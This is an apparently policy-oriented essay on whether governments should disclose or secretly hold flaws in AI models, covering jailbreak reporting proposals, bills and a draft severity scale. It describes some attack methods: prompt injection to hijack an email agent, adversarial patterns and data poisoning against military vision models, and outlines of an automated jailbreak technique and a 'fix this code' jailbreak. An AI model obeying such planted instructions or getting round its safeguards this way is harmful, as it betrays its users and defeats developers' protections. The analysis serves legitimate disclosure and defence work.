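This argument from trust supports disclosure only while governments value the access that developers voluntarily give them. A government that could compel developers to submit their models would depend less on their goodwill, and an intelligence agency that attacks a public chatbot through an ordinary account hardly depends on it. But customers' trust matters too. Schneier wrote in 2014 that the NSA's actions had caused widespread distrust of American internet products, and foreign buyers of American AI models could react the same way.

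British agencies have already endorsed disclosure for AI flaws in general terms. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, AISI and NCSC staff considered how far software disclosure methods could work for bypasses of AI safeguards. They welcomed the reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommended that developers define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses first, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't make a model safe. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass and how to handle one that works on several companies' models.

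The NCSC's support is notable because it is part of GCHQ, which has uses for secret flaws. But the advice is about how companies should receive reports from outsiders, and it does not commit GCHQ to reporting the flaws it finds itself.

Developers have also asked for better reporting, though mostly from one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, a statement for the British government, called for a "responsible disclosure process" through which developers would tell each other about significant risks and remedies. Anthropic was testing such a process with other AI companies and promised to share the lessons with governments. The statement cited software disclosure, in which governments take part, as a model, but did not ask governments to report every flaw they find. Gleave similarly wants researchers to have a safe way to report jailbreaks, arguing that companies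 can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

### Adversaries' models and flaws that nobody fixes

The case for disclosure is weakest when only an adversary uses the flawed model. Suppose the Chinese military runs its own modified version of a Chinese model on a closed network, and an American agency finds a way to hijack it that works only because of the modifications. No American hospital or company uses that version. Disclosure would protect only the adversary, and the developer would have no reason to share its next model in return.

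Many cases are less clear, because people in the United States also use Chinese open-weight models. But telling the developer may not protect them, since the developer can't update the copies they have downloaded. After the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, pointed out that disclosure programmes now have to consider modified copies that nobody controls. To reach the people running those copies, the government might have to publish a warning, which attackers could also read.

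The same difficulty arises with any flaw that attackers can exploit faster than users can fix it. The Cisco firewalls whose passwords could be extracted had been off the market since 2009, but some were still in use in 2016. AI could make such cases more common by finding far more flaws. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) reported in April that makers had patched fewer than one percent of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. Disclosing more flaws to overwhelmed makers might protect few users for some time, and each additional person who knows of a flaw could leak it. This is a stronger objection to publishing flaws than to telling makers privately, which is all that most supporters of disclosure ask for at first.

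Schneier also described a case in which private disclosure could backfire. Suppose the NSA learns by spying that China has built a weapon around a software flaw but has not yet used it. If the NSA tells the software's maker, a patch will disable the weapon, but China can switch to a flaw the NSA doesn't know about. If the NSA says nothing, it knowingly leaves Americans open to attack. Schneier did not say which it should choose.

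## The case for keeping some flaws secret

Officials who defend secrecy usually defend it only for some flaws. Rob Joyce, who published the VEP charter in 2017, rejected the view that spying should always come before network defence. But he also called immediate disclosure of every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", and wrote in his White House post that he knew of no country that practised it. His predecessor, Daniel, wrote in 2014 that a huge stockpile would leave Americans unprotected, but that this was no reason to "completely forgo this tool". An agency that discloses a flaw may lose intelligence that could stop a terrorist attack or the theft of a company's designs. It may also lose the chance to look inside a hacker's computer and find more dangerous flaws that the hacker is using.

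Aitel and Tait (2016) went much further in *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong*. Tait had worked for GCHQ and for Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws. The two called the VEP itself inherently "harmful to intelligence operators", because it lets officials without the relevant expertise take away tools that took years to build. They accepted disclosure mainly when an agency would not use a flaw, or when the flaw was too dangerous to leave open, for instance because Americans used the software heavily and adversaries hardly did.

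### Targets that nothing else can reach

Aitel and Tait said police need a zero-day to open a locked iPhone, read end-to-end encrypted messages or identify a user of the anonymity network Tor. They also said that before hacking, an intelligence agency had to put a human source at risk to tap a line in a foreign country, often for a few scraps of information. Joyce said some hackers are so capable that their actions might go undiscovered unless the government can break into the systems they use.

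Critics reply that a flaw can be useful to investigators without being secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Using and Disclosing Technology Vulnerabilities* notes that investigators also exploit known flaws that nobody has patched yet. In *Lawful Hacking*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) propose that police report every flaw to the maker as soon as they find it. They argue that police would still have enough usable flaws for wiretaps because makers and users are slow to fix them.

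That would probably work against an ordinary suspect with an old phone, but it would work less well against a foreign ministry that installs updates promptly. Aitel and Tait also called the idea of brief use followed by disclosure "mindbogglingly terrible". They wrote that an agency takes about two years to make full use of a new flaw, because an exploit has to work reliably against modern defences and few people can write one, though they gave no source for the figure. If they are right, Schneier's six-month limit on secrecy would often run out before the agency had used the flaw at all.

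### Hacking instead of weakening encryption

The FBI has complained for years that new technology is cutting it off from suspects' communications, a problem it calls "going dark". One remedy is to make companies build in access for the police, as Congress did for telephone networks in 1994. The results worried security researchers. In Greece, someone used a similar built-in wiretap to listen to the calls of the prime minister and other senior officials. Bellovin and colleagues therefore preferred that police break into a suspect's device through an existing flaw rather than add a new weakness to everyone's software.

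Aitel and Tait also argued that an intelligence agency unable to hack a particular target may instead collect communications in bulk, which invades the privacy of far more innocent people.

Both arguments are good reasons to let governments hack but weaker reasons to let them keep flaws secret. Bellovin and colleagues wanted the police to hack and to report flaws immediately. Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, doubted that hacking was a safe substitute for built-in access, and observed in *New Whitepaper* (2018) that nobody had thoroughly explored the security risks of hacking. According to the resulting study, which Stanford CIS summarises in *Government Hacking Makes Everyone Less Safe*, hacking gives governments a reason to hoard flaws that criminals might steal or find, and a reason to push for less secure software. If the second point is right, a government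 that hacks may still try to weaken encryption.

### Patches that expose old operations

Suppose an agency used a software flaw to break into a foreign ministry two years ago, and the ministry keeps recordings of its network traffic. The agency now tells the software's maker about the flaw. The maker issues a patch, and security companies publish a pattern for detecting attacks that use the flaw. The ministry can search its recordings for that pattern, discover the break-in and trace the spying software the agency left behind. It may also learn a new method of attack. The agency might not realise for a long time which of its operations the ministry has found.

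Aitel and Tait advised American operators to assume that Russia does this. They compared a rule that makes flaws "expire" after use to "an acetylene torch to burn sources and methods".

This is probably the best argument for secrecy that outsiders tend to overlook. But it applies only to flaws that an agency has already used, so it isn't a reason to keep a new one secret. Secrecy also doesn't remove the danger, because if a criminal finds the same flaw or a thief leaks it, the maker will patch it and the ministry can run the same search. The argument gets stronger every year that an agency goes on using a flaw, because disclosure could expose more operations. At each annual review under the VEP, it would favour keeping the flaw secret for another year. The NSA reportedly had more than five years of operations at risk of exposure by the time it had to warn Microsoft about EternalBlue.

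### Rivals that keep theirs

Joyce expected criminals and hostile states to keep finding and exploiting flaws whatever the United States did. Aitel and Tait expected the same of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. China has since begun requiring companies to report new flaws to the state.

When the United States discloses a flaw that a rival also holds, both lose the use of it, so what the rival does matters less. Joyce thought such overlap unlikely, and Aitel and Tait wrote that experts saw no clear evidence of it between American zero-days and those of Russia or China. In their view, a disclosure means the United States loses a tool it paid to find or license, while the rival keeps all of its own and some of the world's richest companies get free security work. They wrote that the report might even help the rival, because Microsoft would send it to a repair team in India that the Indian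 or Chinese government could penetrate.

Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* replied that the process exists to protect people in the United States as well as to serve American intelligence agencies. Those agencies already work under limits that their adversaries do not accept, such as the rules on collecting information about Americans. A patch protects American hospitals even if Russia does not disclose the flaws it finds.

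Just Security also gave Stuxnet as an example of overlap. The program, which attacked Iran's nuclear facilities with the suspected involvement of the American government, used a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut files. Its makers probably added an exploit for that flaw around March 2010, and by June researchers were reporting attacks through it, before Microsoft had a patch. But the researchers came across the flaw by finding Stuxnet itself, so the example may show that a secret weapon exposes its flaw by spreading, rather than that someone else found the flaw independently. Just Security had already replaced an earlier Stuxnet example that was wrong. In 2016, both sides had little data on how often rivals find the same flaws.

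Aitel and Tait wanted to replace case-by-case review with broad goals, such as giving the Pentagon first claim on flaws in anything Iran commonly uses. They thought disclosure might do more good if the NSA gave software makers hundreds of flaws at once, since fixing one flaw barely slows a skilled attacker. Just Security objected that officials would examine each flaw less carefully in a batch, and that the NSA might hold only a few dozen.

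All of these writers were discussing ordinary software. Whether the case for secrecy also applies to AI depends on what an agency could do with a flaw in an AI model.

### Hijacking a foreign target's AI agent

An official in a foreign ministry uses an AI agent to sort email and draft replies. An intelligence agency can hijack the agent by sending an email with planted instructions, without a password or access to the ministry's network. To do so, it needs to know which agent the official uses, what the agent can reach and whether the agent asks for permission before sending anything. If the agent is a commercial product, the agency can buy a copy and practise on it.

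The agency could not count on such a flaw lasting. When CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. An unreported flaw can last longer, but a developer that hosts its own model can retrain it at any time, and an unrelated update might break the attack. Using the flaw is also risky, because the instructions stay in the official's inbox in plain language and the developer may have a record of what the agent did. Aitel and Tait's worry about recorded traffic applies even more here, since a suspicious reader needs much less skill to understand a planted sentence than to reconstruct a software exploit.

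The flaw could last for years if the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, because the model's developer cannot see the attack or update the ministry's copy. The agency can also download the same model to rehearse the attack. But an attack that works on the public version might fail if the ministry has customised its copy. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, pointed out that a flaw in a model tailored to one user may not work on another user's version, even when both started from the same base.

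CAISI's attack shows that a government team can build such a hijack. The evidence that a spy agency would want one is indirect. Agencies have spent years breaking into phones to read messages, and hijacking an AI agent with access to someone's mail would also let them do that. Press reports about the NSA and AI in 2026 describe the use of an AI model to attack ordinary software, rather than the hijacking of an AI agent.

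### Deceiving an adversary's military AI

Armed forces use AI for tasks such as picking out vehicles in images. An opponent might paint a pattern on a missile launcher that makes the software overlook it, or slip misleading examples into the software's training data. Designing the pattern requires the model or something close to it, and corrupting the data requires access to the people or systems that collect it. Both are difficult to get when the model runs on a closed military network.

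Lohn and Hoffman used the missile launcher example to show why such attacks are less useful than they look in a laboratory. The software may examine the launcher in many frames, and a single frame from a badly shaded angle can expose the deception. The attacker also cannot easily find out whether the pattern works on the real system before relying on it in a war. These limits applied to attacks on image recognition in 2022, and they don't show how well an attack on a newer military language model would work.

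A deception that works could last a long time, because the adversary may not notice what its software has missed. Even if the adversary notices, fixing the flaw can create a new problem. Lohn and Hoffman gave the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank but easier to trick the software into detecting a tank where there is none.

The clearest public programmes are defensive. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran one called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Researchers have to develop attacks to test such defences, so this work gives a government some of the knowledge it would need to deceive other countries' AI systems. The work is weak evidence that the government plans to do so, and even weaker evidence that it has done so in combat.

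Keeping an AI flaw secret is easiest to justify when only the adversary uses the model. But a method that fools the adversary's image software might also fool the American military's. The government would then have to protect its systems without alerting the adversary, and companies with similar software would get no warning. Lohn and Hoffman noted that Britain does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw does not make such software secure. They warned that officials could apply the same reasoning to a great many AI systems and leave users unaware of the risk.

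### Getting past an American developer's refusals

An agency might also want a jailbreak for its own work, to get an American model to write an exploit or analyse surveillance data when it would otherwise refuse. This use requires the least access of the three, because anyone with an ordinary account can type in the jailbreak.

However, the jailbreak might stop working if it is used heavily. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic disrupted a range of operations by people misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. An agency running hundreds of suspicious requests through a public account would look much like these users, and would reveal its methods to the company.

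American agencies have the simpler option of asking the developer for a model that refuses less. The NSA had access to an early version of Mythos by April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was calling Anthropic a danger to national security. The NSA's British counterparts had access through UK AISI.

Curry (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, cited the Financial Times and other reports that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring offensive operations. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and help staff use it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Neither account established whether the NSA had used Mythos in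 a live operation.

Intelligence agencies also tested Mythos on the government's own secure networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports an official's more careful account, that the model found certain flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Either way, the government got one of the most capable hacking models in existence with the developer's help, and a jailbreak of the public version would have been a poor substitute.

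### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the best public evidence of how much an American agency wants fewer restrictions and how it tries to get them. During contract talks, the Pentagon demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which it said AI was not yet reliable enough to control. In a February statement, Anthropic said the Pentagon would sign contracts only with companies that accepted "any lawful use" and removed their safeguards in these two cases.

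The talks failed, and the Pentagon moved to end its dealings with Anthropic. On 4 March the company received a letter designating it a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The title uses the administration's name for the Defense Department.

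The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

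The Pentagon wanted the restrictions removed badly enough to blacklist a major American supplier and defend the decision in two courts. It pursued this through contract terms and public pressure. A secret jailbreak would not have met its needs, because the contract would still have forbidden the use. It would also have increased the risk of a model refusing in the middle of an operation, because the jailbreak would have worked only until the developer's next update.

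Other companies were more willing, and the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows "all lawful purposes", but with conditions. OpenAI provides the model only through its own cloud, runs the safety systems itself and does not supply versions with the "guardrails off". In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said that other AI companies had reduced or removed guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these companies, but if its description is accurate, some agencies already have models that need little jailbreaking.

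Contracts don't cover every agency or every purpose. OpenAI's agreement excludes intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless they sign a separate contract, according to CDO Magazine. Access can also end suddenly, even when the company doesn't object. In June, the White House's own limits on Mythos 5 cut off parts of the NSA (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency in that position might find a saved jailbreak useful. But it could also turn to another supplier, or download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing, which would keep its requests off a company's servers.

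A hostile intelligence service has fewer choices than the NSA, since Anthropic will not send engineers to help it. Some try to use American models anyway. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports that the operations Anthropic disrupted included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. The campaign's operators may not have needed a jailbreak, but people like them have more use for one than the NSA does. If the NSA kept a jailbreak of Claude secret, it would gain little that it could not get by contract, and it would leave open a weakness that a foreign service might also find.

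## The case for a separate process for AI flaws

People who argue for disclosure and people who argue for secrecy both assume that an agency finds a flaw, one company can fix it, and officials decide whether to tell that company. Jailbreaks often don't match this description, because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and developers and officials may disagree about whether it matters. Some researchers therefore want a standing procedure for AI flaws, in which qualified people receive reports, test them and judge how dangerous the flaws are before anyone decides what to do.

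### From adapting software practice to replacing it

The early advice was to adapt existing disclosure policies. In their 2022 CSET report, Lohn and Hoffman worked out how those policies would handle typical machine-learning flaws. They expected fixes to be slow and partial, leaving users to do more to protect themselves, so they recommended informing users and their security teams as well as the maker. They also wanted more reports to include a working attack, because the owner of a customised model may have to try the attack to see whether it works there, whereas the owner of an ordinary program can usually check for a flaw without exploiting it.

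Following this advice would give more people more detail about AI flaws. The risk of doing so was small in 2022, when Lohn and Hoffman thought most attacks were too unreliable to do much harm outside a laboratory. It is larger with a universal jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

In July 2022 CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center convened security staff from industry, academics, lawyers and officials to discuss the same problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants wanted to experiment with extending existing cybersecurity processes to AI. They generally avoided proposing sweeping legal changes, partly because researchers had carried out most of the known attacks in laboratories. They also recognized that it can be hard to say what counts as a flaw. For example, wearing sunglasses makes a facial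 recognition system less accurate, but it is hardly an attack.

Four years later, many companies had still not extended their processes to jailbreaks. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security bugs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that the government had no settled way to judge a jailbreak either. Several proposals followed within weeks.

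### A government desk for jailbreaks

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most detailed plan for a government process. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by CNAS research assistant Ben Hayum, proposes that CAISI and the NSA meet developers every month to compare the current state of attack and defence.

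That balance can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that red-teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a defence without finding a universal jailbreak. In February UK AISI announced its automated technique, which begins by adding random distortions to forbidden requests so that a few get past the classifier. The attacker uses the share that gets through to judge whether a change to the attack text has helped. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while improving the text, until the attack works on normal requests. In April UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

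CAISI and the NSA would also run a standing process for incidents. If a university laboratory reported a jailbreak in Claude, government testers would reproduce it, try variants and run it on other developers' models. They would then know whether the whole industry has the problem, and whether an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model. In June the only published comparison of this kind came from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

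The testers would rate the jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality is the range of requests it works on, from a single prompt to many prompts across unrelated fields such as hacking and biological weapons.
- Depth is how long it keeps working. Some jailbreaks get one answer, while others last through a conversation or through hours of work by an AI agent. UK AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.
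- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting material is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

The response would depend on the rating. In mild cases, the developer would patch the jailbreak. More serious cases might require redesigning the safeguards, limiting access to users with verified identities, or withdrawing the model. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, for instance if a jailbreak enabled many more people to attack hospitals.

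Hayum did not say which ratings would justify which response, or how long the assessment should take, so officials could still have ordered Fable 5 offline under his plan. But they would first have had test results from several models, and a developer could have disputed a particular rating.

### An independent clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have an organisation outside government run the process. In August 2026, their first concern was researchers who find a jailbreak and have nowhere safe to send it. The non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, although a high grade would embarrass them and might help someone sue them.

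Anthropic has shown that a more open arrangement is possible. After the Fable 5 dispute, it began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks of that model from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement or payment. Researchers can report the same finding to other companies, and can publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other developers to adopt this policy, and want it to cover biological and other dangers too.

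In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would check who its submitters are, grade each jailbreak against a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give the developers a reasonable but limited time to fix their models. Afterwards the finder could publish the work and collect a reward funded by the developers, and the clearinghouse would publish figures such as how long each model took to fix.

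The model for this is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has passed reports between finders and software makers since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool suggests that the 2022 workshop's advice to extend existing processes may still work, but AI developers can ignore the reports.

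### Who holds the flaw, and who can delay disclosure

| | CNAS proposal | Clearinghouse proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the working attack first | CAISI and the NSA | An independent organisation |
| When developers learn of it | No stated deadline | At the same time as the government |
| Who judges its severity | CAISI and the NSA | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |
| Who can delay publication | The government, with no stated limit | The clearinghouse, until the embargo ends |

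Under Hayum's plan, the NSA could have a working jailbreak before the developer knew about it. The NSA would have to tell the developer to get the flaw patched, but the plan wouldn't stop it from using the jailbreak in the meantime. Under the clearinghouse, an intelligence agency could also use a jailbreak during the embargo, but it couldn't prevent the warning and would have to expect a fix at any time.

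Neither plan clearly covers flaws that the government finds on its own. Hayum's process handles newly reported jailbreaks, and the clearinghouse would take reports from users and outside researchers. If the NSA discovered a way to hijack a foreign ministry's AI agent, neither plan would require it to submit the discovery.

### Bills in Congress

The reporting bill that has advanced furthest, H.R. 9333, would set up a way to collect AI flaws but does not address what the government may do with them. Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer based it on NIST's National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws. Developers could voluntarily report weaknesses in their models to a similar federal programme, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. NIST would help develop severity measures and norms for when to publish, and would report to Congress within three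 years. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, but the full House does not appear to have voted on it. An earlier version cleared a committee in September 2024, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024).

The bill would partly settle what counts as a flaw. The 2022 workshop borrowed its definition from CERT/CC's guide, under which a vulnerability allows someone to violate a security policy. The committee's version of the bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), uses nearly the same words but also covers violations of policies on safety and other undesirable effects. A jailbreak that produces weapons advice would therefore count even though nobody steals any information. But the bill has no rule for flaws that an intelligence agency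 wants to keep secret.

Senator Mark Warner's bill is the only one of these to address the VEP directly. He introduced it on 21 July as part of a larger package described in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give the VEP agencies 90 days to report on whether their process can handle AI flaws. Its definition of those flaws expressly includes attacks that get around a model's safety mechanisms, so it would remove some of the doubt about jailbreaks under the current charter.

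If the agencies found the VEP inadequate and thought the public interest justified reviewing these flaws, they would have 30 days to create a separate review track within the VEP, rather than a new institution. The agencies that might want to keep AI flaws secret would also decide whether those flaws deserve review.

They would also have to consider the workload, because one question in the bill is whether reviewing AI flaws would produce too many notices to developers. The concern is realistic. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A board that meets monthly could not examine each one separately.

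Another part of Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to the most capable models, including their parameters, at least 21 days before release. The NSA's director would share "relevant guidance" from the tests so that companies could choose to reduce the risks, but would not have to report every flaw. Mandatory access would also weaken one practical reason for the government to report flaws, since a developer that felt cheated could no longer refuse to hand over its next model. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

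Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about certain dangerous capabilities and incidents. Each report would have to describe any safeguard failure the developer knew was involved. The department could pass these reports to intelligence agencies, and the public could not obtain them through freedom of information requests. The government couldn't use a report to regulate or penalise the developer, but the bill doesn't forbid an intelligence agency from using a reported flaw against someone else. A House committee has had the bill since 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

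### A scale for jailbreaks

Any of these processes would need a way to distinguish a nuisance from an emergency. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and scores them on four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused.
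- Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (no real concern) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the final level, but they can raise it, for example if a repair will take a long time or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation at CJS-0.

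Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it, because other tools can now find the same flaws.

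### Rating the Amazon finding

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 is a useful test case because much of the method is public. The scores below are estimates based on the published facts, not official ratings.

| Criterion | Public facts | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit demonstration | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, high if officials were right |
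| Breadth | The request worked on several flaws, and in one case produced exploit code | Above zero, but disputed |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was three ordinary words, but the researchers made test scripts by hand | Probably in the middle |
| Discoverability | Amazon found it within about two days of release, and Moussouris had described it publicly by 15 June | Highest after publication, unclear before |

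Capability gain decides the result. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, it scores zero on capability gain and the finding is CJS-0. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, also noted that the method, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful ability, combining several flaws into an attack without human help.

If Amazon instead reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, as sources told Axios, capability gain might score 3 or 4. Together with the highest score for discoverability, that would put the jailbreak high on the scale. Anthropic's published tests don't rule this out.

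Anthropic's own rules don't settle the matter either, because Amazon's researchers got both repairs and exploits from Fable 5. Anthropic classes repairing simple or known flaws as benign, but writing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block.

The breadth score depends partly on the same missing evidence, but it can't be zero because the technique worked on more than one flaw.

The draft's scoring of discoverability has a problem. It gives the highest score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Amazon's finding arguably fitted both descriptions before Moussouris's post. For a government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret, the chance that someone else will find it matters more than whether the first finder can keep quiet.

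The scale would have narrowed the argument in June without ending it. Officials and Anthropic could have first agreed to measure capability gain with a test like the one thezvi proposed, and then argued about whether to withdraw the model.

### Can developers grade themselves?

Anthropic and its partners wrote a scale that others can use to judge their products. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares this to software makers running the system that scores their own flaws. Its author would prefer a neutral body to run the scale, such as OWASP, a security organisation already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The author has a stake in that project as a founding member. The other founding members include people from the NSA and NIST as well as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so developers would still have a say but would not own the scale.

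Who runs the tests may matter more. A developer that compares its jailbroken model with weaker ones can choose easy flaws, find no capability gain and stop testing. Government testers or a clearinghouse could choose harder flaws.

But an outside reviewer also needs the trust of both officials and developers. Anthropic asked Moussouris to examine Amazon's paper, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", as Kahn reported. Both would find it harder to dismiss a panel they had each accepted before the incident.

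Even a fair score can mislead if it ignores circumstances. The standard scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how bad a flaw could be in general. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a method that also considers factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is far less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers, but the draft AI scale does not measure that difference. The draft scale is also a poor guide to agent hijacking, because an attack that reads a minister's email may be very valuable to a spy even if it gives nobody new hacking skills.

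### A store of jailbreaks, and the missing rule on secrecy

A central collection of working jailbreaks would be a target for thieves, as the theft of the NSA's exploits showed. The collection would also grow, because the clearinghouse would keep attacks for developers to train their classifiers on. Supporters can answer that CERT/CC has handled unpatched software flaws for decades, and that developers and government institutes already keep jailbreaks. A short embargo would also limit how long each attack was useful to a thief. The clearinghouse could delete the full text of an attack once every affected developer had confirmed a repair, though older copies of open-weight models would remain vulnerable.

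A government desk might have trouble getting reports, because the Fable 5 episode may have made researchers wary of telling officials about small jailbreaks. Hayum's idea of matching the response to the rating would partly address this, but researchers would need to see that minor findings led to minor responses.

None of these proposals states when the government may keep an AI flaw secret. Warner's bill comes closest, because it could bring AI flaws under the VEP's existing test, which leaves the government discretion. Supporters of the other plans can fairly reply that those plans address a different problem. If an outsider reports a jailbreak to a clearinghouse and everyone is notified at once, an agency has little opportunity to keep it secret.

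That reply does not cover flaws the NSA finds in its own tests. For those, a separate process would also need rules on who must submit them, what could justify secrecy and how long secrecy could last. A severity score could not replace these rules, because a high score gives a developer reason to repair a flaw quickly but may also give an intelligence agency reason to keep it secret.

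## How soon do others find the same flaw?

The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL for years before anyone reported it. In April 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently, within days of each other. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that no such *rediscovery* will happen, or at least that the second finder won't be a criminal or a hostile state.

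Much of the disagreement about secrecy is over how likely others are to find the same flaw. Joyce thought rivals seldom knew of the same flaws, in which case secrecy does the public little harm. Schneier thought that different people often find the easier flaws at around the same time. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the rate of rediscovery, and their main estimates differ by a factor of two to four.

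### The RAND collection

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied 207 flaws that a group of vulnerability researchers had collected privately over 14 years. Outsiders almost never see such collections, and Ablon and Bogart believed this one resembled what a sophisticated state might hold. They checked which flaws had since become public and found that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days and about 5.7 percent after a year.

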